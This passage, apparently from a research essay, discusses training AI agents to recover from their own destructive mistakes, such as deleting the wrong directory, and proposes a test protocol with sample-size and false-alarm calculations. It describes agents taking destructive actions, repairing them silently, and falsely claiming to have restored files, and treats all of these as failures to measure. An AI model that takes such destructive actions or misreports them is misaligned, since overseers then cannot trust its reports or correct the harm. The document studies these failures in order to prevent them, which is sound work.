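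Branching starts from the agent's own mistakes. The developer saves a copy of the sandbox at each risky step and, when a check finds a mistake, restarts the agent several times from that copy. With eight restarts each, 80 mistakes yield 640 recovery attempts that can be compared fairly during training. Some restarts should begin many steps after the mistake, since agents often discover errors late. But the attempts still cover only 80 situations, and the agent could learn their details instead of a general skill, as models did with particular mathematics problems.

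Choosing tasks that provoke mistakes would help more. If conflicting edits, confusing directory names or similar difficulties raised the rate to one mistake in 50 runs, the same 80,000 runs would produce 1,600 mistakes. Restarting eight times from each would give 12,800 attempts at recovery. But branching requires a check that detects the mistake, and while a sandbox can restore a disk exactly, it can only simulate how a customer reacts to a message sent in error.

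Neither method helps if the agent never recovers, because there is nothing to reward. An expert can take over at that point, as in Lauffer and colleagues' software experiments, and the agent can learn from what the expert does next. But the expert could fix a problem without mentioning the earlier mistakes. For safe recovery, developers should tell the expert that it is responsible for the whole run and keep only the recoveries that end in an accurate report. Before training, they would also need to remove any hints given to the expert, or the agent will learn to wait for warnings it won't receive.

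The three views of self-correction call for different work from developers. If reward is essential, developers should put most of their effort into sandboxes, branching and a reward that covers the deletion, the repair and the report. If training on the agent's own mistakes is enough, they still need branching and must collect new mistakes as the agent changes, but an expert can write the recoveries. If well-made traces are enough, they can write a large library of accidents and reported recoveries once and use it for many agents.

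How well a library would work probably depends on the mistake. A deleted directory, like a failed tool, looks the same to every agent, so inserted examples should transfer well once the agent has looked at the disk. The doubt that prompts it to look is harder to copy. An agent deletes the wrong directory because it believes that directory is the right one, and an inserted command doesn't reproduce the reasoning behind that belief. To learn when to doubt itself, the agent needs to train on its own mistakes, with its own reasoning still in the history. It therefore seems reasonable to train first on correction traces, so that the agent sometimes restores what it deleted and reports the mistake, and then to reward it for doing so after its own failures. None of these experiments has tested that sequence on destructive actions.

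### A test on the agent's own errors

The evidence above leaves out either the agent's own harmful actions or what it does about them. A test of safe recovery would need both:

1. Run the agent in a sandbox that keeps an independent record of every change. Use one set of ordinary tasks to measure how often it makes dangerous mistakes, and another set designed to provoke them.
2. Find the mistakes from the record, not from the agent's account. Let each run continue without a hint, a warning or an instruction to check.
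3. For each mistake, record whether the agent noticed it, how many steps that took, whether it stopped the harm from spreading, whether it undid what could be undone without causing new harm, and whether it reported the mistake accurately. Count silent repairs separately.
4. Include mistakes that nobody can undo, for example by leaving out the backup. In those cases, the agent should stop and report the loss. Claiming to have restored the files counts as a failure.
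5. Score the runs without mistakes too. Count a false alarm whenever the agent reports a mistake it didn't make, reverses a correct action or stops work without a reason.
6. Test the agent before and after training, and have both versions also continue from each other's mistakes, in case those that remain after training are harder.

Researchers need about 140 mistakes from each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35% in the share of mistakes the agent notices. That takes 140,000 runs per version if the agent makes one mistake per 1,000 runs, but only 7,000 if it makes one per 50, so the tasks designed to provoke mistakes are necessary. The ordinary tasks are still needed to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes in normal use. Even if 3,000 ordinary runs produced no mistakes, researchers could conclude only that the true rate is probably below one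 in 1,000.

False alarms are easy to underestimate in such a test. Suppose an agent reports 90% of its dangerous mistakes and raises a false alarm in 1% of its other runs. If it makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 runs on the provoking tasks, it makes 180 true reports and 98 false ones, so about 65% of its reports are true. If it makes only ten mistakes in 10,000 ordinary runs, it makes nine true reports and about 100 false ones, and users would soon learn to ignore its reports. For half of its reports in ordinary use to be true, it could raise a false alarm in at most about one in 1,100 runs without a mistake.
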